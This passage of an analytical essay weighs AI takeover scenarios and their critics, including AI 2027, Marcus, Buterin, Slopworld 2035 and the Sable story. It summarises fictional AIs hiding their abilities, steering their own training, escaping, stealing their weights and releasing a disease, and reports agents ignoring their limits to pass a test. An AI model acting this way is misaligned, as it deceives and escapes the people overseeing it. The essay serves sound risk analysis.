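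The reviewer on MIRI's site largely agrees with the story's conclusion but calls the plot "unrealistically smooth". Real projects run into trouble, and the next few years could bring a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack, harsh tariffs on computer chips or a scandal involving an important chief executive. Some surprises would speed AI up, but the reviewer thinks others could slow it down by more. Repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step therefore produces a schedule that is too fast. Builders and programmers make the same mistake when they plan as if nothing will go wrong.

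The reviewer points out that adding surprises to fix this would make the story look more like real history but less likely to come true, because each particular surprise is improbable.

Suppose there are 20 possible surprises, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. The probability that none of them happens is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The probability that only one particular surprise happens is 0.1 × 0.9^19, or about 1.4%. A story with no surprises is therefore nine times as probable as a story with exactly one named surprise, although there is an 88% chance of at least one surprise. A forecaster who has to write a single story should leave out all the surprises, even though that story will probably be wrong.

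The same reasoning explains how 2027 could be the most likely year even though the team expected a later one. If 2027 has a probability of 20% and the following years have 15%, 12%, 10% and so on, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the event will probably happen after it. The reviewer predicted that people would look back at the story and complain that it was too fast, and wished the team had warned them more prominently.

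The reviewer also expected the world to be "more crazy" than in the story, with more leaked secrets, closer competition and more AIs misbehaving in public. In the story, Agent-4 never tries to escape its data centre, because waiting serves its goals better. The reviewer thought that real agents would try to escape at around the point the story reaches in August 2027. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a year before that date, in July 2026, in a messy incident of roughly that kind.

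### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that the story persuades through thriller writing instead of forecasting. He compares its effect to the Linda problem. He says the story never makes clear how each AI leads to the next, and that it turns to politics at some of the technical gaps, so readers learn about Agent-3 by hearing that the President has seen it.

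He is particularly doubtful about Agent-2, which improves by learning from data that other AIs generate. Companies can do this for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to do it for questions such as how a war between India and Pakistan would go. He also says that the supplement on timelines shows only that superhuman programming could arrive in 2027. He reads just one of its three forecasts as giving even a 50% chance of that.

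Marcus then multiplies. He supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent:

0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^−11, or about 1 in 26 billion.

He concludes that the chance of people being replaced within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero", and that an asteroid is much more likely to hit him.

Marcus's calculation is a clear example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He says he assumes independence for simplicity, but the steps depend heavily on one another. If an AI had already become better than every human programmer, the next advance would be much more likely than it looks today. The product would be 0.4% if each of the eight steps had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, and 17% if each had an 80% chance, so the answer depends almost entirely on a number he picked for illustration.

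The product is meant to be the probability that the whole scenario happens as described, but Marcus uses it as the probability that humanity loses control within a decade by any route. He acknowledges that a late step would delay the outcome rather than prevent it, and that he can't promise human-level AI won't arrive within ten years. His objections to particular steps are much stronger than his arithmetic, and a reader who shares his doubts about data for subjects where answers can't be verified has good reason to expect slower progress.

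Marcus also objects that stories like this one speed up the race they warn against, by helping AI companies raise money and encouraging hawks in both countries. If he is right, that is a reason not to publish the story, but it doesn't make the story less likely to come true.

### Buterin's test of consistency

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks whether the details of the race ending are compatible with each other, setting aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive. In that ending, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and people can copy their minds into computers. A year later, nearly everyone dies of an infection. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same.

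Buterin thinks that even present technology could greatly slow the spread of an airborne disease. By his rough figures, cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing 15 by 18 gives about 0.8, so each case would lead to less than one new case on average and the outbreak would die out. The factors multiply only if the measures work independently, and a designed disease might evade the tests. But the world in the story is far richer and more advanced than today's. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors and air filters.

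He applies the same test to computer security. If a hundred million superintelligent AIs couldn't write software without exploitable flaws, he says, then superintelligence isn't nearly as powerful as it's assumed to be in the story.

The test works because one detail of a story can make another less likely. Suppose an engineered disease would have a 60% chance of killing nearly everyone in a world with today's medicine, but a 20% chance in a world that can cure ageing. If a story includes the cure, the 20% figure applies, however believable the disease seems on its own. Readers used to stories in which each step supports the next may overlook two details that conflict.

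In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo (2025) answers that the defences would have to come from an AI on humanity's side, and that the race ending contains none. Nobody in that ending works out how to make AIs loyal. The leading AIs all share an interest in leaving people exposed, so they could cure diseases to win trust and still neglect whatever would protect people from an attack. Abram Demski makes the same point in the discussion and adds that Buterin's argument requires a world with many more independent AIs than the story has.

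This makes the details fit together, but it adds another burden, because the AIs now have to produce medical miracles and poor work in biological defence without anybody becoming suspicious. Tom Davidson, also in the discussion, suggests that OpenBrain's staff could catch them by asking human experts for the fifty most promising defences and comparing that list with the AI's. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about what a missing project meant. He says the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, but hasn't concluded from the company's neglect of certain reforms that it is evil.

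They also disagree about how far behind a friendly AI could safely be. Kokotajlo fears that a gap of six months would be too much. Davidson thinks it would matter little, because installing equipment all over the world would take the attacker years too.

The cures are an illustrative detail. According to the review on MIRI's site, the AI would probably put little early effort into curing ageing. A version of the story without the cures would avoid much of Buterin's objection, but not his more general argument that a world rich enough to build a robot economy in two years could also build good defences.

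Buterin's hopeful scenario is also a conjunction, because its defences work only if three conditions all hold. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack them all at once, and it mustn't control public opinion so completely that nobody prepares. The defences don't have to stop an attack entirely, though. An AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of even partly failing.

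Kokotajlo concedes that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the story, and blames the pressure to keep it short and simple. He can imagine a messy war instead of a sudden massacre, but he still expects humanity to lose it once governments trust a deceptive superintelligence. He challenges Buterin to write a few pages describing who builds the defences, when, and why the AIs fail to stop them, and predicts that the attempt would reveal problems. The team had hoped to start this kind of argument. The two men disagree mostly about whether anyone will have a trustworthy AI nearly as strong as the deceptive one.

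### How the early predictions turned out

Some of the story's predictions were precise enough to grade. It has AI agents in mid-2025 scoring 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. In February 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the team, and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened and judged that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to "more like 75%".

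AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would take about 49 months and arrive in spring 2029. At 75%, it would take about 43 months and arrive in late 2028. These estimates are rough because the story's later progress depends on AIs accelerating research and might not slow down in proportion. The team had already pushed back its estimate for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half in July 2025.

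A pace of 75% means that the dated history is already false, although many of its parts have come fairly close. If a story has 30 independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, 27 will be right on average, but the chance that all 30 are right is only 4%. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, was also not entirely true, but it would have been a useful guide. Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists the exceptions: American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came years earlier than predicted, and a wave of AI propaganda never came.

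The grading is weaker evidence about the scenario's ending. The team says its forecasts up to 2026 had much firmer support than the later ones because the early forecasts largely extended existing trends. Someone who expected equally fast progress and perfectly obedient AIs would have scored just as well on the 2025 predictions. Accurate early predictions should make a reader more confident in the scenario's pace, and therefore in the chance that dangerous AIs will exist soon, but they provide very little evidence about whether those AIs would turn on people.

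### Slopworld 2035

titotal, the physicist who had looked into "diamondoid bacteria", wrote a story of the opposite kind. In *Slopworld 2035* (2025), AI never becomes brilliant. It remains mediocre, people trust it anyway, and the result is a nuclear war. titotal claims that this has some advantages in likelihood over stories about superintelligence, but also warns that stories get readers to suspend disbelief. The warning applies to both scenarios. Marcus makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, that readers of fiction accept gaps which they would question in a forecast.

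*Slopworld 2035* might seem more likely than *AI 2027* because it doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, or an AI with hostile goals or a secret plan. Mediocre AI already exists, and governments already have the weapons. The story therefore relies more strictly on existing means than *AI 2027* does, and its gradual decline resembles the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes.

But the story's burdensome details are now about society instead of technology. People have to keep trusting AI for years despite its mistakes, and the critics who notice must have too little influence to change that. Governments must let AI affect decisions about nuclear weapons, and when it makes a serious error, the officials in charge have to act on it. The story requires all of these steps, although each could happen in several ways. Readers may accept them more easily than neuralese simply because they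 sound like ordinary human folly.

Suppose that mediocre AI is certain to exist and that five social conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do. The story then has a probability of about 3%. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance of leading to disaster if it does, that supposedly more fanciful danger has a probability of 6%. Some other guesses would make the story about mediocre AI the more likely of the two.

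Applying Buterin's test also reveals a tension in titotal's premise, because a mediocre AI is less likely to be trusted. It will make visible mistakes, which usually reduce trust, whereas a superintelligence could hide its failures. The tension is weakest where nobody can check the results. For example, a system that warns of nuclear attack might run for decades without facing a real one, and its users could easily take the lack of disasters as proof that it works.

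*Slopworld 2035* also has a less severe ending in one respect. If RAND's researchers are right that some people would probably survive even if every existing warhead went off, the scenario leads to a terrible war and perhaps to the collapse of civilisation. Extinction would take further steps, which would be hard to make plausible with no hostile AI left to hunt the survivors.

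## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its one extinction scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story about the end of humanity, one with a hostile AI, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Part I argues that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. Part II, "One Extinction Scenario", tells this story in three chapters, as one way this could happen. Part III calls for an international ban.

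Kraus (2025) sets out the argument of Part I in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and no law of physics prevents it. They grow AIs instead of designing them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do. Training an AI to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, but perhaps not the ones its makers intended. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, and they ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would use the world for those goals instead of keeping people alive. It would win any fight because it would think faster, copy itself and find strategies nobody had foreseen.

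None of these steps includes a specific weapon. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, even the objection that the authors are imagining impossible technology is answered in Part I, in the chapter "We'd Lose".

### The story of Sable

Sable is an AI that belongs to a fictional company, Galvanic. It has a lasting memory, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and gets cleverer the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to see how many hard mathematical problems it can solve. If each list of numbers counts as one word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

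During the run, Sable starts thinking in terms that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise, and it begins to plan an escape. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It also shapes its answers so that the next round of training will preserve its goals. After Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, some of the copies contact one another. They steal the numbers that make up the model and run an unmonitored copy on chips rented with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable recruits people, sabotages rival companies and gains access to biological laboratories.

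Sable needs people to maintain its data centres, so it doesn't use the laboratories to kill everyone. It releases a disease that seems like a mild cold and then causes cancer. People give AI more computing power to look for cures and more of the jobs that sick people can no longer do. With enough computing power, Sable improves itself into a true superintelligence. Once robots or microscopic self-copying factories can do the work, it no longer needs people, and it either kills them or lets them die as its industry covers the planet.

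| Stage | What Sable uses | Existing or exotic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Becoming clever enough | Lasting memory, reasoning in numbers, one mind spread over 200,000 chips | Exotic, though a plausible extension of current methods |
| Escaping and growing | Hacking, stolen money, rented chips, human recruits | Existing |
| Making people dependent | Human laboratories and a newly designed disease | Partly exotic |
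| Taking over the economy | Computing power and jobs that people hand over | Existing |
| Doing without people | Robots or microscopic factories | Robots partly exotic, factories wholly |

Sable has largely defeated humanity, in Karnofsky's sense, before it has any molecular machines. It disempowers humanity mostly by existing means, and the story needs exotic ones only at the beginning and the end. If the microscopic factories were impossible, part of the ending would fail, and Sable would have to wait for robots that could run an economy.

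The disease also has to do less than the one RAND considered, because it has to make people desperate for help but doesn't have to reach every isolated community. The scenario is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's own objection to pandemics.

### The authors on their own details

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They explain that each choice they made may seem plausible, but just a few such choices make any particular path very unlikely. They think an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it if many paths lead there. On another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose this story because it's "plausible and easy to write", and they call every detail "an opportunity for that story to be wrong". Yudkowsky is applying the rule from *Burdensome Details* to his own scenario.

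They also expect the real future to contain strange events that nobody would believe in a novel, so they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They sketch three other openings:

- A breakthrough lets AIs learn or remember much better than before.
- Progress stalls for years, until somebody finds a better algorithm.
- No breakthrough ever comes. AI spreads through the economy while people patch its misbehaviour, and on some ordinary Tuesday the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

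Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for ten stories or a hundred, which they think might be more convincing. But all these stories require that somebody eventually builds AIs that could defeat humanity and that want things incompatible with human survival. More stories wouldn't answer a reader who doubts either point, though the unpacking effect might still make that reader more worried.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the story can't settle this, and write that the arguments in Part I are "what ultimately carry the case". They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. In their experience, the optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align with the goals its makers intend. The exercise is useful, but it can't show which stories are unrealistic, which is what the two sides disagree about.

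Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made parts of the story harder for Sable. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they could have had Galvanic simply order Sable to improve itself, and skipped from the start of the story almost to the end. The question list on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that they made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". This resembles Yudkowsky's earlier lower-bound argument that an AI able to win with a handicap could also win without one.

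But Sable also has advantages. It is the smartest AI in the story. Kraus points out that Sable's world has no meaningful AI regulation, that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and that nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. In the real world, people traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, although those agents weren't trying very hard to hide. The story gives a lower bound on how clever an AI would have to be only if the real world is at least as unprepared as Sable's.

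### What the reviewers rejected

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, thinks the book is a good introduction for ordinary readers but dislikes the story. He objects mainly to the technique that lets Sable think with all its chips at once. He says it might be possible, but the authors don't justify it, and it turns a future in which many AIs improve over years into one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If they think the technique is likely, he says, they should defend it, because this is where they disagree with more moderate pessimists. He also finds the hacking and the plague needlessly dramatic, since he expects companies to give AIs control of the economy without being tricked.

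Alexander does not object to telling stories about AI. He accepts a weaker form of the general argument and puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, retold the story without the technique in a video about the book, which it introduced in March 2026 in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* The presenter found the book compelling and ended up more worried, but acknowledged its many negative reviews. A companion document, AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists what the video changed. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. Some changes were made to fit the story into 40 minutes, and others were meant to show that "more capable versions of the technology we already have might be sufficient".

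The retelling answers Alexander's complaint and makes Sable's abilities more believable, but it also makes Sable's secrecy harder to believe. Because the new version uses separate copies, it relies more on the coordination that Karnofsky assumed. An AI that thinks in words also has thoughts that people can read more easily.

The video's reference page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists research on how realistic the story is, including work on AIs that resist being shut down or realise they are being tested. Each study supports at most one step of the story, but the story needs every step to occur in the same AI.

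Collier's *More Was Possible*, a hostile review in Asterisk magazine in September 2025, attacks the book's general argument. She makes fun of the diamond-strength molecular machines but doesn't base her case on them. In her view, the argument depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book mentions in two sentences and never defends. If AIs improve gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker ones and will have more than one chance to get things right. "Details matter", she writes, because slightly different stories of takeover call for different research and laws.

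*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the story's AI can't improve itself much until well after humanity has lost control, a choice meant to show that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. It compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted late. People know a good deal about spacecraft, but they would get only one chance to deflect the asteroid. People would learn something from weaker AIs that tried to take over and failed, but they wouldn't get practice with an AI that could succeed.

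That reply shows that gradual progress wouldn't remove the danger, but not that disaster would still be nearly certain, which is the claim Collier was disputing. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. For that to happen through a superintelligence, someone has to build it, its goals have to be hostile and it has to succeed. By the conjunction rule, each of these would have to be at least 99.5% likely. If years of studying weaker AIs gave people even a 1% chance of getting the goals right, 99.5% would be too high.

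Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject both the book's general argument and its storytelling. They complain that it offers parables and a fictional AI instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say their own work on AI will destroy the world. Other hostile reviews also criticize the storytelling or the argument. The standfirst of The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls the book partly "third-rate sci-fi", while Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the book's reasoning as a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

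| Reviewer | Rejects details of the story? | Rejects the general argument? | Objects to telling a story? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander | Yes, above all the thinking technique | No, but is far less certain | No |
| 80,000 Hours | Changes several, without calling them unrealistic | No | No, it retells the story |
| Collier | In passing | Yes, as the book presents it | No |
| Kraus | Yes, mostly about how people react | Calls it unproven | No |
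| Barnett and colleagues | Not individually | Yes | Yes, when stories replace evidence |

Kraus also finds hope in the story, because each obstacle Sable gets past is a place where people might stop a real AI. Companies could treat unreadable reasoning as a warning and guard their models better, and laboratories could tighten their security. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Sable had other options at every step, a point they say they tried to emphasise.

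### Whether anything could count against the claim

Critics find that answer maddening. Hickey made the same complaint about an earlier book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a LessWrong question titled *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*. Hickey wrote that if someone closes off one road to extinction, "a new one will pop up", so no amount of evidence will ever be enough.

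A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a typical conversation about how AI would kill everyone. Someone asks for the method and is told that it doesn't matter, because you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess without predicting his moves. Someone else suggests nanobots. A third person explains why nanobots are implausible and is told that this misses the point. The post adds that this reluctance to be specific makes it harder to prepare, because people can't block the easiest routes to extinction if nobody discusses them.

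The comparison with chess relies on evidence that nobody has about AI. Carlsen has played thousands of games, and both players start with the same pieces. If he had to start without his queen and rooks, a spectator could reasonably ask how he planned to win. An AI would start without a body, factories or an army, and there is no record of a superintelligence competing with humanity.

Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about the AI's goals. They ask for a theory that predicts something about the AIs that come before a hostile superintelligence, and don't demand the superintelligence itself as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail and cheating on programming tasks, and say that their theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. They also object that Yudkowsky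 and Soares treat an AI's friendliness as very weak evidence because companies train AIs to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone.

Friendly behaviour can be weak evidence, but it has to count for something if unfriendly behaviour counts. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that an AI has dangerous goals. A test would reveal serious misbehaviour 30% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the AI misbehaves, the probability of dangerous goals rises to

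0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75.

If it behaves well, the probability falls to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44.

A single good result therefore changes little, but ten independent ones would bring the probability down to about 7%. The results aren't independent if the AI can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to worry about that, but millions of ordinary conversations must still be some evidence, as Barnett and colleagues argue.

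### Testing capability and goals separately

One commenter, apparently Lukas Gloor, replied to Hickey that anyone can examine a finite list of routes one by one and reject the conclusion if all are implausible. Richard Kennaway observed that an aeroplane can fail in many places and fixing one defect leaves the others, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable. But engineers can learn from wrecks which failures really happen. Kokotajlo thought Hickey had misunderstood falsifiability, but conceded that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true.

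A fourth commenter reduced the argument to three premises: superintelligence is possible, nobody knows how to align one, and an unaligned one could be catastrophic. The first two don't mention any route to extinction. A critic can examine what AIs are able to do and what goals they have, and ask what evidence on each point would count against the claim, instead of disputing specific routes such as nanobots and pandemics.

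| Part of the claim | Strong evidence against it | Weak evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs will be capable enough | AIs stop improving at long plans and inventions despite more computing power | One proposed weapon turns out not to work |
| | AIs that outperform experts still can't get money, chips or helpers in realistic exercises without being caught | An AI much weaker than the experts fails |
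| Their goals will be dangerous | Researchers learn to read an AI's goals and correctly predict its behaviour in new situations | The AI says that it is friendly |
| | AIs keep the intended goals as they gain ability and freedom, and inspectors reliably find hidden goals that others have planted | The AI behaves well when it knows it is being tested |

AIs have kept improving so far. The evidence about goals is more mixed. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ignored the limits set for them, but they did so to pass a test people had given them.

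Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to discount such tests. Engineers can study only AIs too weak to win, but their methods have to work on the first AI that is strong enough. Hickey similarly noted that a government can explode a nuclear weapon in a desert to see what it does, but no one can safely try out a superintelligence. So no test beforehand could refute the claim about goals outright, but tests can still reveal a trend. If dangerous goals become rarer and easier to detect as AIs grow more capable, the claim becomes less probable. If an advocate would dismiss even that trend, no evidence could count against their claim.

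The claim about capability can also become immune by definition. *Contra Collier on IABIED* explains that the "It" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world". On that definition, nobody needs evidence about weapons to conclude that "It" could take over, because an AI without a workable route wouldn't be "It". Doubts about routes become doubts about whether anyone will build such an AI. An advocate can't use this strict definition to defend the title and then switch to a looser one, such as an AI better than people at most mental tasks, to argue that companies will soon build it.

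### When a refuted route may be replaced

An advocate can fairly replace a refuted route with one they named beforehand that has its own support. They should also check that the same objection doesn't apply to the new route, and lower their estimate by whatever the old route had added. A route they think of only afterwards might still work, but it needs better evidence, because someone trying to save a conclusion will usually find something that sounds possible.

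The end of Sable's story meets this standard fairly well. The story included robots from the start as an alternative to microscopic factories, and engineers can examine existing robots and estimate what they lack. The new version in the video is also a fair replacement, because Yudkowsky and Soares had already described a future without breakthroughs, and AI companies already run many copies of their models. Each replacement has its own requirements, which the advocate has to count.

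The reply that a superintelligence would think of something else is harder to judge. It has some support, since people failed to foresee many decisive weapons. It is reasonable to set aside some probability for routes to extinction that nobody has imagined, as long as that probability doesn't grow each time a known route fails.

Suppose an AI is capable and hostile, three named routes each have an independent 20% chance of working, and there is a 10% chance that some unforeseen route would work. The probability that at least one works is

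1 − 0.8³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.54.

| Named routes refuted | Probability that something works |
| --- | --- |
| None | 54% |
| One | 42% |
| Two | 28% |
| All three | 10% |

Someone who still says 54% after all three routes have failed has raised the allowance for unforeseen routes from 10% to 54% without new evidence. If the failures had a common cause, they may even be a reason to lower that allowance. A critic who has refuted only the nanobots has reduced the overall figure to 42% and still has two routes to refute.
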